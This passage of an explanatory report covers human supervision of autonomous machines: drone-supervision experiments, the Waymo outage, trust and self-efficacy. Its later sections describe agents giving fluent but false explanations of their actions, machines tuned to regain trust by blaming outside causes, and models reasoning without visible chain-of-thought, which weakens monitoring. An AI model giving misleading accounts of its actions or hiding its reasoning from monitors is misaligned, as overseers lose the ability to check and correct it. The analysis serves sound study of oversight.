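Cummings and Mitchell measured how long simulated drones waited for attention. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones that were attacking targets. The researchers divided them into four groups of three, which had different amounts of help from the software:

- a schedule in the form of a table
- the same schedule as a coloured timeline
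- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds

Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

On average, the drones waited 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, and 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, the operator left a drone circling after forgetting to fire at its target, or let one fly into a dangerous area.

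The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was not doing any other task at the time. Most of the delay therefore came from operators who had time to act but did not know they needed to, rather than from a queue of known problems. This happened more when the session as a whole was more demanding.

Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% with the software that fired by itself and by up to 67% with the other designs. The group that received suggestions struggled most in the harder session. Its members fixated on the busy periods the software predicted and lost track of what the drones were doing at the time. Groups of three are too small to rank the four designs with any confidence. The effect of the harder session is more certain, because all twelve people did both sessions.

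### Vigilance and overload in the same shift

Research on vigilance centers on people's failure to notice rare events. Detection typically declines during a watch, mostly in the first 20 to 30 minutes. The psychologist Joel Warm argued that close watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. This would explain why people often report a high workload in tasks where very little happens. Other researchers attribute the decline to boredom and dull experimental displays.

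Giving an operator more machines may not solve the problem. The operator has more to do and may be less bored, but dangerous events on each machine are as rare as before, and the operator looks at each machine less often. If each search aircraft makes one unsafe detour in 20 hours, an operator with four aircraft will see one about every five hours, among many safe detours.

Vigilance failures and overload can also follow each other within minutes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe military operations as long periods of inactivity followed by intense action, when the operator must quickly understand a new situation. An operator whose attention has drifted starts the busy period with an outdated understanding of what the machines are doing. A workload rating for the whole shift could be moderate even if both problems occurred.

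The experiment with 101 students that Matthews describes shows more directly what happens when operators have too much to do. In it, distress predicted errors under high load. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) gives the full results. Each student supervised four aircraft for an hour. The two main tasks were to count the diamonds among the symbols on an image and to check whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph before it authorised a strike. The software recommended an answer each time and was right in 80% of cases.

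Lin varied the students' workload by adding smaller tasks, such as answering messages and comparing pairs of digits, so that they had either 6 or 14 tasks a minute.

| Average result | 6 tasks a minute | 14 tasks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (TLX) | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Accuracy on the main tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Recommendations followed | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Images never opened, per main task | 3.9 | 8.4 |

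The busier students left more than twice as many images unopened, but their accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. They seem to have coped mainly by skipping work, especially the harder task, in which they left an average of 12 tank photographs unopened. An operator who looks only at accuracy on completed work could easily miss this kind of overload.

The students did not rely more on the software when they were busier. They followed slightly fewer of its recommendations overall, but the drop just missed statistical significance. The drop was clearer for the tank photographs, from 75.4% to 70.5%.

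Lin also varied the degree of automation. Some students had to accept or change every recommendation (management by consent). For the others, the software carried out its own recommendation unless they chose a different answer within 20 or 30 seconds (management by exception). Management by exception did not reduce workload. Students using it followed slightly more recommendations (75.6% against 72.8%) and left more images unopened (7.1 against 5.1). These results may overlap, because the software still made decisions about unopened images, which could look like reliance.

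The students were 82.3% accurate on the diamonds and 75.7% accurate on the tanks, while the software's recommendations were right 80% of the time. Human supervision therefore added little accuracy on the first task and seems to have reduced it on the second. Lin counted images that timed out under management by consent as errors, which explains part of the shortfall. The students also had only about an hour of training, so a professional crew might do better.

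Management by exception is riskier when the operator has little time to veto a decision. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report that operators of the US Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in automatic mode. That was too little time to deal with false targets, a known problem with the radar. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in the spring of 2003, and investigators turned their attention to the automatic mode.

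Lin's research group also ran a longer and easier version of the simulation to study vigilance. For two hours, 131 students supervised four aircraft, with only about two tasks a minute. They had to approve or change every recommendation the software made. The software was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Both groups reported a low workload, with average TLX scores of 32.3 and 39.7.

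Among students with the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank photographs was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see that the aircraft had nearly finished their routes. Both groups also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes. Performance on the easier task of counting diamonds declined less. The decline began later than it usually does in vigilance experiments, perhaps because the students could switch between tasks. The late recovery suggests that motivation affected performance, along with the fatigue that comes from having little to do.

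On the tank task, the students accepted fewer recommendations as time went on, even when the software was right 86.7% of the time. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting more. The students' reliance on the software fell from too much at the start to too little at the end. Assessing its advice may have felt like an extra task, so they dropped it. This fits Lin's result for the busier students. If it also holds outside the laboratory, operators may make less use of automated advice when they are overloaded or tired, which is when designers most expect it to help.

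### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants for its driverless taxis answer questions sent by the cars' software, which can reject the answers. The assistants do not watch or drive the cars. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

That is more than ten times the four drones that each person supervised in the experiments by Lin and by Cummings and Mitchell, but the jobs are different. A remote assistant does not have to notice that a car is in trouble, and a car that rarely asks for help can have a very long neglect time. Outsiders cannot calculate that time because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

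On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the sudden increase in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked streets that were already congested.

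According to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a hearing at City Hall in March 2026, the cars handled the outage well at first, but as it continued into the evening they sent more requests and the answers took longer. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this probably confuses stoppages with cars. Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. The SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

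A rough calculation shows how this could happen to a system that normally has plenty of capacity. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 8,400 requests an hour, nearly three for every car in the fleet. Now suppose that 800 cars in a blackout each need an answer after every two minutes of driving. These are the same times as for the search aircraft, so the fan-out is five and the company would need 160 assistants. With 70, each car would wait more than three minutes for every answer, even if no other cars needed help. The times are invented, but the calculation shows why the average workload on an ordinary day is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs when one event affects hundreds of cars.

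Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if each request goes to a different person as a separate problem. The fan-out formula has the same weakness because it assumes that a delay to one machine does not create work on another.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Missy Cummings, who had measured waiting times with Mitchell in 2008, said it showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman's description seems right. It is sensible for a single car to request confirmation at a dark junction,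 and Waymo says it introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars. But the company had kept a rule that generated more requests than its staff could answer in a large outage.

Waymo has since changed the rule. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company director told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent a similar backlog, but it removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo introduced it. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often the assistants were catching mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

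Remote assistants also make mistakes. The report from Senator Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The report suggests that the assistant may have been unfamiliar with US road rules or that the video may have been delayed. Companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

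### Several software agents at once

A person can start several software agents on different jobs and return to each when it finishes or asks for permission. The fan-out formula applies here too. If an agent works for 10 minutes and its user needs 5 minutes to review the result, the user can keep three agents going (10 ÷ 5 + 1). If a better agent works for an hour but produces output that takes 30 minutes to review, fan-out is still three (60 ÷ 30 + 1). The user is interrupted less often but has just as much to read, and a mistake made in the first few minutes may affect an hour of work before anyone sees it.

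The user can raise fan-out much more easily by not reading the agents' work. Someone who approves the 10-minute agent's work after 5 seconds could in theory run 121 agents. Olsen and Goodrich define interaction as what an operator does to keep a robot effective, and a careless approval does not keep an agent effective. An employer who measures only how many agents each person runs could mistake this loss of oversight for higher productivity.

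Many practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues approved requests by default or had become less careful over time, but the survey does not show that supervising several agents was the cause. Someone supervising a single agent may also stop reading requests because the last hundred were harmless, which is closer to a vigilance problem than to overload.

Careless approval is easy to understand given how long careful reading takes. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. The user then spends about 67 minutes reading for each harmful request, even if they catch every one. That is worth the time if the request would have deleted a company's records, but not if it would have misplaced a file that the user can restore in a minute. Running fewer agents would help a user who approves carelessly because they are overloaded, but a user who has stopped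 expecting trouble needs fewer harmless requests.

Software agents can also all go wrong at once, as Waymo's cars did. Several agents that use the same language model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and an outage at one online service can stop them all. When the agents make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt the user to look more closely, and a busy user may take their agreement as confirmation.

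## Uncertainty about a machine's intentions

Someone who supervises several machines has to leave some of them unwatched, and the risk depends partly on each machine's goal. A camera can confirm to the operator of the search aircraft that the third one is flying inland, but not whether it will turn back at the river or carry on until it runs low on fuel.

### What "intention" means for a machine

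The word can refer to three different things about the aircraft:

- its current goal, such as checking a river mouth for wreckage
- its planned next action, such as flying two kilometres upstream and then turning round
- the purpose its designers gave it, such as finding missing boats without endangering anyone

An operator can know what a machine will do next, the reason for its current action, or the purpose it was built for without knowing the other two. A display of the next two kilometres of an aircraft's route doesn't explain a detour, and knowing that the aircraft was built to find boats doesn't reveal where it will go next. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of transparency that lists a machine's intent separately from its future plans. The three can also conflict. An aircraft built to find boats may save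 fuel instead of searching because its software gives fuel too much weight.

A traditional autopilot's purpose, current goal and next action are hard to separate. Its purpose is to follow a route, its current goal is to reach the next waypoint, and its next action is to turn towards that waypoint. An operator who has the route and knows the active mode can therefore work out all three.

Some people object that "intention" is a misleading word here. The aircraft doesn't want to find anybody, and an operator who thinks it does may also expect it to have common sense or loyalty. The worry is reasonable because, according to Stowers and colleagues, people tend to judge sufficiently intelligent machines much as they judge each other, and look for human likeness that may not exist. The word can also draw attention away from the company that set the software's priorities.

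Operators have to predict what an autonomous machine will do, whether or not they describe it as having intentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that hardly anyone can predict a chess program's next move by tracing its calculations, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it is trying to win and asking which move would help. The operator of an autonomous aircraft is in a similar position. In *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, Funke, Lyons and colleagues (2022) count inferring intent among the core teamwork factors relevant to working with machines.

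This reply justifies using goals to make predictions, but not the other expectations that come with the word. It also assumes the machine is working properly. A chess program with a bug may make a move that no goal explains.

### Performance, process and purpose

When operators cannot fully understand a machine, they rely on it partly according to how much they trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. An operator who trusts an aircraft's planning software may still fly by hand because switching the software on would take too long.

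Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose:

| Ground for trust | What the operator wants to know | Autopilot with fixed waypoints | Aircraft that chooses its own detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What it does, and how reliably | Earlier flights on similar routes | Earlier detours, which may have little in common |
| Process | How it works, and whether that suits the situation | Rules that an engineer can look up | Planning software that weighs many factors |
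| Purpose | Why it was built, and whether this use fits | To follow a route | To find the boat, balanced against fuel, weather and safety |

Purpose matters for both machines, but an operator can usually check just once that the autopilot's purpose fits the job. If the job is to follow a route and the autopilot was built to follow routes, there is little more to ask. An aircraft that chooses its own detours has to balance its goals each time. An operator who has seen it make fifty sound detours over open water still knows little about what it will do when the best place to search lies inside a busy flight path. Knowing that the designers put safety above finding the boat lets the operator make a prediction about that case even if it has never come up.

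Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust based on someone's motives was less fragile than trust based only on their reliability. If the same is true of machines, an operator who understands what an aircraft is for should lose less trust after one bad detour. But purpose in their model means what the designers intended, and software can fail to carry out those intentions. An operator who trusts the stated purpose may overlook evidence that the aircraft is working toward a different goal.

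The kind of mistake also matters. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, distinguish a robot that misjudges a situation, for example by failing to detect a threat, from one that makes a choice with a downside, such as taking the faster route instead of the safer one. Better sensors might prevent a misjudgement, but a robot can make such a choice with every sensor working, and the operator then has to decide whether its priorities are acceptable. Only a machine with some freedom to choose can make the second kind of mistake, although a designer can build a bad trade-off into any machine.

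### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a machine can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead people to rely on a machine when they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust can lead people to reject a useful machine, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Both examples involve traditional automation.

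An operator's trust can match a machine's average reliability but be wrong for each type of situation. Suppose that two-thirds of an aircraft's detours are over water, and that 90% of the detours over water are sound but only 60% of those over land. Overall, 80% are sound. An operator who expects 80% everywhere trusts the aircraft too little over water and too much over land. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust lacks specificity. Specificity is harder to achieve with a machine that makes its own choices, because the operator may not know which differences between situations affect those choices.

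People who readily trust automation do not necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs further investigation.

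People may be more likely to overtrust a machine they believe is intelligent. In the experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people identified threats and decided whether to use lethal force, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Some reversed their decisions when the robot disagreed, and these reversals were linked to how intelligent they thought it was. Among those who changed their minds about a threat, people who rated the robot as more intelligent became more confident. Changing a decision is sensible if the robot knows better, but a person's impression that it is intelligent is weak evidence that it does.

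### A robot as a tool or a teammate

People may think of an advanced robot as a sophisticated tool or as a teammate with some human qualities. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this difference affects trust. Each of 118 students played a soldier checking a city route ahead of a motorcade with a robot partner. The pair stopped at 24 scenes with few, some or many signs of danger, such as broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. After about 20 seconds, the robot reported by text that the area was safe or threatening and gave a reason.

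For half the students, the reasons were physical, such as a heat reading that suggested a fire. For the rest, they were psychological, such as facial temperatures that suggested someone was suspiciously stressed. The researchers expected physical reasons to make the robot seem like a tool and psychological ones to make it seem like a teammate. They also expected students to trust the physical judgements more, as people had in an earlier study with written scenarios.

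Trust did not differ overall between the two groups. It depended much more on whether the robot's report matched the scene. Trust was about 4 on a five-point scale when the robot called a calm scene safe or a dangerous-looking one threatening, and about 2.5 when the report and scene conflicted. When the robot reported a threat in a calm-looking scene, students trusted physical evidence slightly more than the other kind of reason.

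Lin and colleagues consider this pattern broadly rational, because the students combined the robot's report with what they could see. That is fair, since nobody told the students whether the robot had been right. But a robot that can detect chemicals or radiation is most useful when a street looks safe and isn't, and an operator who believes it only when it confirms appearances gets little benefit from its sensors. The low ratings for conflicting reports also come from only two scenes, a calm one that the robot reported as threatening and a dangerous-looking one that it reported as safe. The researchers limited the number to keep the robot believable.

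The teammate view mattered more for differences in trust between students. Before the task, the students had rated their confidence in robots that make psychological judgements. This confidence predicted trust when the robot gave psychological reasons (correlation 0.42) but not when it gave physical ones (−0.10). An operator's trust may therefore depend more on prior attitudes when a robot gives psychological reasons, so two operators could treat the same warning differently.

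However, the experiment was a fairly weak test of tool and teammate views. Students rated how far the robot was making psychological judgements, and the average was 3.24 out of 5 in the group with psychological reasons and 2.81 in the other. Many students in both groups may therefore have thought of the robot in much the same way.

### Communicating, anticipating and coordinating

A person who works with a machine as a teammate has to give it the information it needs, anticipate what it will do and fit their work around it. Stowers and colleagues write that, to coordinate well, a machine must be reliable, accept direction, communicate its intentions, and recognise the status and intentions of its teammates. If it does these things badly, the person has to do more of the coordinating.

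Experienced human teams coordinate largely without talking. Each member acts on an assumption about what the others are likely to do, which saves time when everyone is busy. Machines are much worse at picking up the cues this requires. Stowers and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a set of five trained programs that beat a team of top human players at the video game Dota 2. The programs performed worse with human partners because they had learned to play with each other. A machine that is skilled at a task can therefore still work poorly with people, and an operator who sees it perform well alone may expect too much of it in a team.

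People also change their behaviour when a teammate is a machine. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which replacing one human player with an AI in a video game led to more coordination failures and worse performance. The remaining players put in less effort, especially in teams with low or medium skill. In a simulated emergency response, mixed teams of people and AI performed worst and all-AI teams performed best.

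Some of the difficulty may come from what people believe about their teammate. Schmutz and colleagues describe a study in which researchers interviewed participants who had been deceived into thinking they were working with an AI. The participants said the AI was hard to communicate with and made a shared understanding harder to develop. All their teammates were human, so software limitations could not explain these complaints. However, interviews are better at revealing what people think went wrong than at measuring how much it affected performance.

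According to Schmutz and colleagues, trust in human teammates tends to grow over time, while trust in AI teammates tends to decline because people overestimate them at first. This decline need not be a problem, since people who begin with too much trust lose some of it as they learn what the machine can do.

### O'Neill's review of 76 studies

The broadest evidence on these teams comes from O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), who reviewed 76 articles in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*. The review covered only experiments and other empirical studies in which at least one person and one autonomous agent depended on each other to achieve a common goal, and it left out studies of physical robots.

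Many of the studies used a simulated drone with a crew of three. A navigator tells the pilot about each target, the pilot and the photographer agree on a suitable height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good enough. Researchers can give one of these jobs to a software agent and compare that crew with an all-human one.

All-human teams almost always performed better than mixed teams. They also volunteered more information about their progress and made fewer repeated requests for it. Software agents can answer questions quickly, but in the mixed teams somebody often had to ask. In one study, however, teams that sent more messages performed worse.

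Fifteen of the articles compared agents with different amounts of autonomy. People generally found the more autonomous agents easier to work with, reported a lower workload and trusted them more. These results seem to contradict the claim that autonomy makes greater demands on people, but they aren't conclusive, for three reasons.

- In 11 of the studies, the more autonomous agent simply did more of the work. It is unsurprising that people had less to do, and this says little about the effect of letting a machine choose.
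- The reviewers counted an agent as autonomous if it could propose an action and carry it out with a person's approval. By that standard, the image-analysis software in Lin's experiment with 101 students qualifies, even in the version that waited for permission. Many of these agents may therefore be traditional automation.
- Every study was a simulation. None of them followed a team at its real work, where people would have months to get used to an agent and serious mistakes would have real consequences.

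In some experiments, a moderate amount of machine decision-making worked better than a high or low amount. With a more autonomous agent, people with poor spatial ability improved the most in performance, while those with good spatial ability became less aware of the situation.

More reliable agents consistently produced better results, while transparent agents produced mixed results. When a human-agent team does worse than an all-human team, experimenters may therefore blame the difficulty of teaming with a machine when the cause is the agent's mistakes. Such comparisons also cannot show whether a software agent is harder to work with than an autopilot, which people do not expect to volunteer information.

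### Repairing trust after an error

After a person makes a mistake, colleagues usually expect an apology or an explanation. De Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018), in *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, argue that autonomous machines should also be able to repair trust, because people are moving from using tools to having relationships with machines that act on their behalf. In this field, trust repair means anything a machine does to restore a person's trust after an act that reduced it, whether or not the act was deliberate.

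Suppose the third aircraft's detour was a mistake and cost the search 20 minutes. Its software could send the operator several kinds of message:

- an apology: "Sorry about the delay."
- an explanation: "The camera mistook a greenhouse roof for a hull."
- a promise: "This will not happen again."
- a denial: "The fault was in the weather data."

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which strategies restore trust after a robot fails. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier research that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective. A promise is risky, because in one experiment a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. In an experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), robots broke people's trust repeatedly, and none of the strategies fully restored it. The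 paper notes that each new failure may have come before trust had time to recover.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, suggest why these strategies have had inconsistent results. They treat trust repair as persuasion and apply the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology. According to this theory, people may be persuaded by a message's content if it contains real information and they have the motivation and mental capacity to think about it. Otherwise they may respond to a simple cue, such as a polite tone.

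The theory predicts that trust regained through thought will last, while trust regained through a simple cue will fade. Repeating an informative message should strengthen its effect, but repeated apologies should work less and less well. Busy people should be less likely to think about an explanation. An operator with four aircraft might therefore respond to the apology and ignore the explanation about the greenhouse, while the same operator with one aircraft might consider whether there are other greenhouses on the route. Pak and Rovira use the theory to reinterpret existing experiments, which differ in many ways at once, so their account still needs a direct test.

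Restoring an operator's trust after an error can also be a mistake. If an aircraft has made 100 sound detours, a simple statistical estimate (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance that the next will be unsound at 1 in 102, or about 1.0%. If that detour is unsound, the estimate for the following one rises to 2 in 103, or about 1.9%, so the operator should trust the aircraft slightly less than before. An apology does not justify restoring that trust, because it contains no evidence about future detours. An explanation may justify it if it identifies a cause that engineers can fix.

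The explanation that best restores trust may also not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes a study of a navigation robot in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation and admitting a problem of integrity was the least effective. A company that trained its machines to regain as much trust as possible might therefore produce machines that blame outside factors whatever the real cause. Researchers could guard against this by measuring whether an attempt to repair trust helps people tell sound decisions from faulty ones, as well as whether it raises their trust.

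### Can a machine be a social stressor?

In *Social stress in human-machine systems*, Sauer, Sonderegger and colleagues define a social stressor as a message that devalues a person, for example by implying that they are incompetent or unlikeable. Such messages usually come from bosses, coworkers or customers, but Sauer and colleagues argue that machines can send them too. People often apply social rules to computers, for example by expecting politeness, even though they know this makes no sense.

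A machine can affect an operator most obviously through its feedback. Negative feedback raised distress in the drone experiment by Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, although that study did not compare a machine's criticism with a person's. A machine may also act on an assessment of the operator, rejecting an instruction or taking over a task because its software calculates that the operator is not coping. Waymo's cars can already reject their remote assistants' answers. An assistant may regard this as a useful safety check or as a sign that the company doesn't trust its staff.

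A machine can also have a higher rank than the person. Sauer and colleagues expect machines to take over some leadership functions, and some evidence suggests that people will obey them. Funke and colleagues summarise an experiment in which a coach told participants to continue a boring task. People complied most with a human coach, but they also complied with a robot, and making it more humanlike had little effect. However, people may follow a robot's instructions without feeling stressed or devalued by them.

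It can be hard to tell whether the machine is the source of the stress. Operators who struggle with a badly designed program may blame the programmers or the managers who bought it. The stress is still social, but it comes from other people through the machine. A politer machine would therefore do little for an operator who resents the decision to install it.

Sauer and colleagues propose methods for studying these effects but do not report a new experiment. They expect people to react to a devaluing message from a machine, though perhaps less strongly than to one from a person. They also warn that performance on the main task may not reveal the effect, because people under stress often work harder to maintain their performance. Researchers should therefore also give participants unannounced tasks afterwards and see whether they volunteer to help.

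A machine can devalue people without being autonomous. A simple program that displays each worker's errors on a wall can be humiliating, even if its rules are entirely fixed. Autonomy gives a machine more opportunities to devalue people, because it can overrule them in situations that nobody planned for. It may also make the devaluation seem more personal, since an operator can dismiss a fixed alarm as a crude rule more easily than a judgement that appears to take their performance into account.

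### When an agent explains itself

Users can remain uncertain about the intentions of a software agent built on a language model, even though they can ask it what it is doing and why. Its answer is usually fluent and fits the situation, but may not describe what caused the action.

An ordinary drone's explanation can come directly from its planning software. If the planner scores two routes by fuel and weather and selects the better one, engineers can display those scores. A language model generates its explanation as more text, with no guarantee that it matches the calculations behind the earlier action. The model may give a reason that people commonly give for such actions, which may be sensible but wrong.

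Suppose an agent chooses one of two suppliers and says it preferred the faster delivery. Its user can test this by running the task many times, changing the order of the suppliers and swapping their delivery times. If the agent keeps choosing whichever supplier is listed first, even when it is slower, the choice probably depended on the order rather than the stated reason. This test is practical for a repeated decision, but few users would do it before approving a single action.

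Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This can be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because a model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first main stage of a model's training.

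People also give wrong reasons for their own actions, but their past behaviour and working habits usually give colleagues a good way to check what they say. A user may have little experience of how an agent behaves in similar situations, and its developer may update the model the following week. Purpose is therefore one of the hardest of Lee and See's three grounds for trust for the user to verify, although it is the easiest for the agent to state.

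False explanations could be especially harmful after a mistake. Pak and Rovira's theory predicts that an informative explanation will restore trust for longer than a bare apology if the person thinks it through and finds it convincing. The explanation doesn't have to be true to have this effect. A careful user who reads an agent's detailed but mistaken account of why it deleted a folder could end up with more lasting overtrust than a careless user who reads only the apology. A separate record of the agent's actions would also help, because it can at least rule out some explanations.

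## Loss of self-efficacy and of the sense of control

An operator deciding whether to overrule a machine must judge their own ability as well as the machine's. Someone who suspects that a detour is unsound may still allow it because they doubt their own judgement more. Bainbridge warned that people who mostly watch a process lose the skill to control it, and a common worry is that they also lose the confidence to try. There is reasonable evidence that skill can suffer, but much less evidence about confidence, partly because researchers have often measured something else.

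### Skill, belief and the feeling of control

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who set out the idea in a 1977 article, distinguished it from the belief that doing the task will have the desired result. The operator of the search aircraft may be sure that flying the third aircraft home by hand would save it but doubt their ability to do so.

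It is easy to confuse self-efficacy with several related things:

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the search aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | What a person can actually do | The operator can fly the aircraft home by hand |
| Self-efficacy | Belief that one can carry out a particular task | The operator believes they could fly it home |
| Self-confidence | A looser term, which researchers often measure as a rating of one's ability at a task, so that it comes close to self-efficacy | The operator rates their own flying at 4 out of 5 |
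| Sense of agency | The feeling of causing one's actions and their effects | The operator feels that they made the aircraft turn |
| Self-esteem | A person's opinion of their own worth | The operator feels that they matter to the search |

The sense of control, self-efficacy and actual skill can each decline without the others. A good driver who moves to the passenger seat immediately stops feeling in control of the car, but can drive as well as before and knows it. A chess grandmaster who loses to a program may feel less capable but still play just as well against people. A retired pilot may still believe they could land an airliner long after losing the skill.

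Self-efficacy also depends on the task. Matthews and Bliuc list computer self-efficacy, the belief that one can use computers well, among the established personality traits that shape how people respond to conventional computer systems. An operator could score high on this trait and still doubt their ability to cope if the software failed.

### How confidence might fade

According to Bandura, people judge what they can do from their own successes and failures, from watching others, from what others tell them, and from bodily signs such as a racing heart. Their own successes count most. In one experiment, people with a severe fear of snakes gained more self-efficacy from handling a snake with a therapist's help than from watching the therapist handle it. Operators of highly automated machines likewise spend most of their time watching. The comparison is imperfect, because fear was the main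 thing stopping Bandura's participants, whereas a pilot who has not flown by hand for a year may have lost skill.

Applied to operators, the theory suggests that when the machine acts more often, operators get less practice and less feedback on their own decisions. Their skill and self-efficacy would then weaken, and they would step in later or less willingly. This would leave them with even less practice, so the decline could reinforce itself.

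Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that losing the sense of agency may also help to explain why operators who are out of the loop are slow to detect failures and take over. They cite evidence that people pay less attention to events outside their control, and that drivers take longer to brake in an emergency when cruise control is on. The braking result fits their proposal, but the drivers may have been slower simply because they had moved their feet away from the pedals.

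| Proposed link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Less practice leads to less skill | Randomised experiments support this for people who are learning a task. The evidence on experts is weaker. |
| Less practice and feedback lead to lower self-efficacy | Research on phobias supports this, but there is little direct evidence from operators. |
| Lower self-efficacy leads to less intervention | A plant simulation supports this for the choice between manual and automatic control, but it did not test emergencies. |
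| A weaker sense of agency leads to worse takeovers | Researchers have proposed this, mostly on indirect evidence. |

### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control each of its three parts by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They generally used a controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when the reverse was true. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers.

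If operators take over when their confidence in their own ability exceeds their trust in the machine, lost confidence could delay a takeover. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a machine at 7 out of 10, but the first rates their own ability at 5 and the second at 3. Both leave the machine in charge. The machine then makes a mistake, and both operators' trust falls to 4. The first operator now takes over, because 5 is more than 4, but the second does not. Before the mistake, this difference in confidence would not have been visible in their behaviour.

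This is harder to apply to an autonomous aircraft. A plant operator who switches a pump to manual control can soon see whether the output improves and adjust their self-confidence accordingly, but an operator who cancels an aircraft's detour never learns what it would have found. Aircraft operators need confidence in their ability to judge the machine's choices, and they may get very little feedback on those judgments.

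### Intentional binding

Researchers can ask people how much control they feel, but people may answer from what they know about the task instead of what they felt. Intentional binding offers an indirect measure. People judge the delay between a keypress and a tone to be shorter when they press the key deliberately than when their finger moves involuntarily. Someone who estimates a 750-millisecond delay at 600 milliseconds shows 150 milliseconds of binding. Researchers usually take stronger binding to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

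Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a simulated flight task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised an aircraft on a set route. When another aircraft got in the way, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to engage it. The software took over these steps one at a time:

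| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Software | Person | Person |
| Third | Software | Software | Person |
| Highest | Software | Software | Software |

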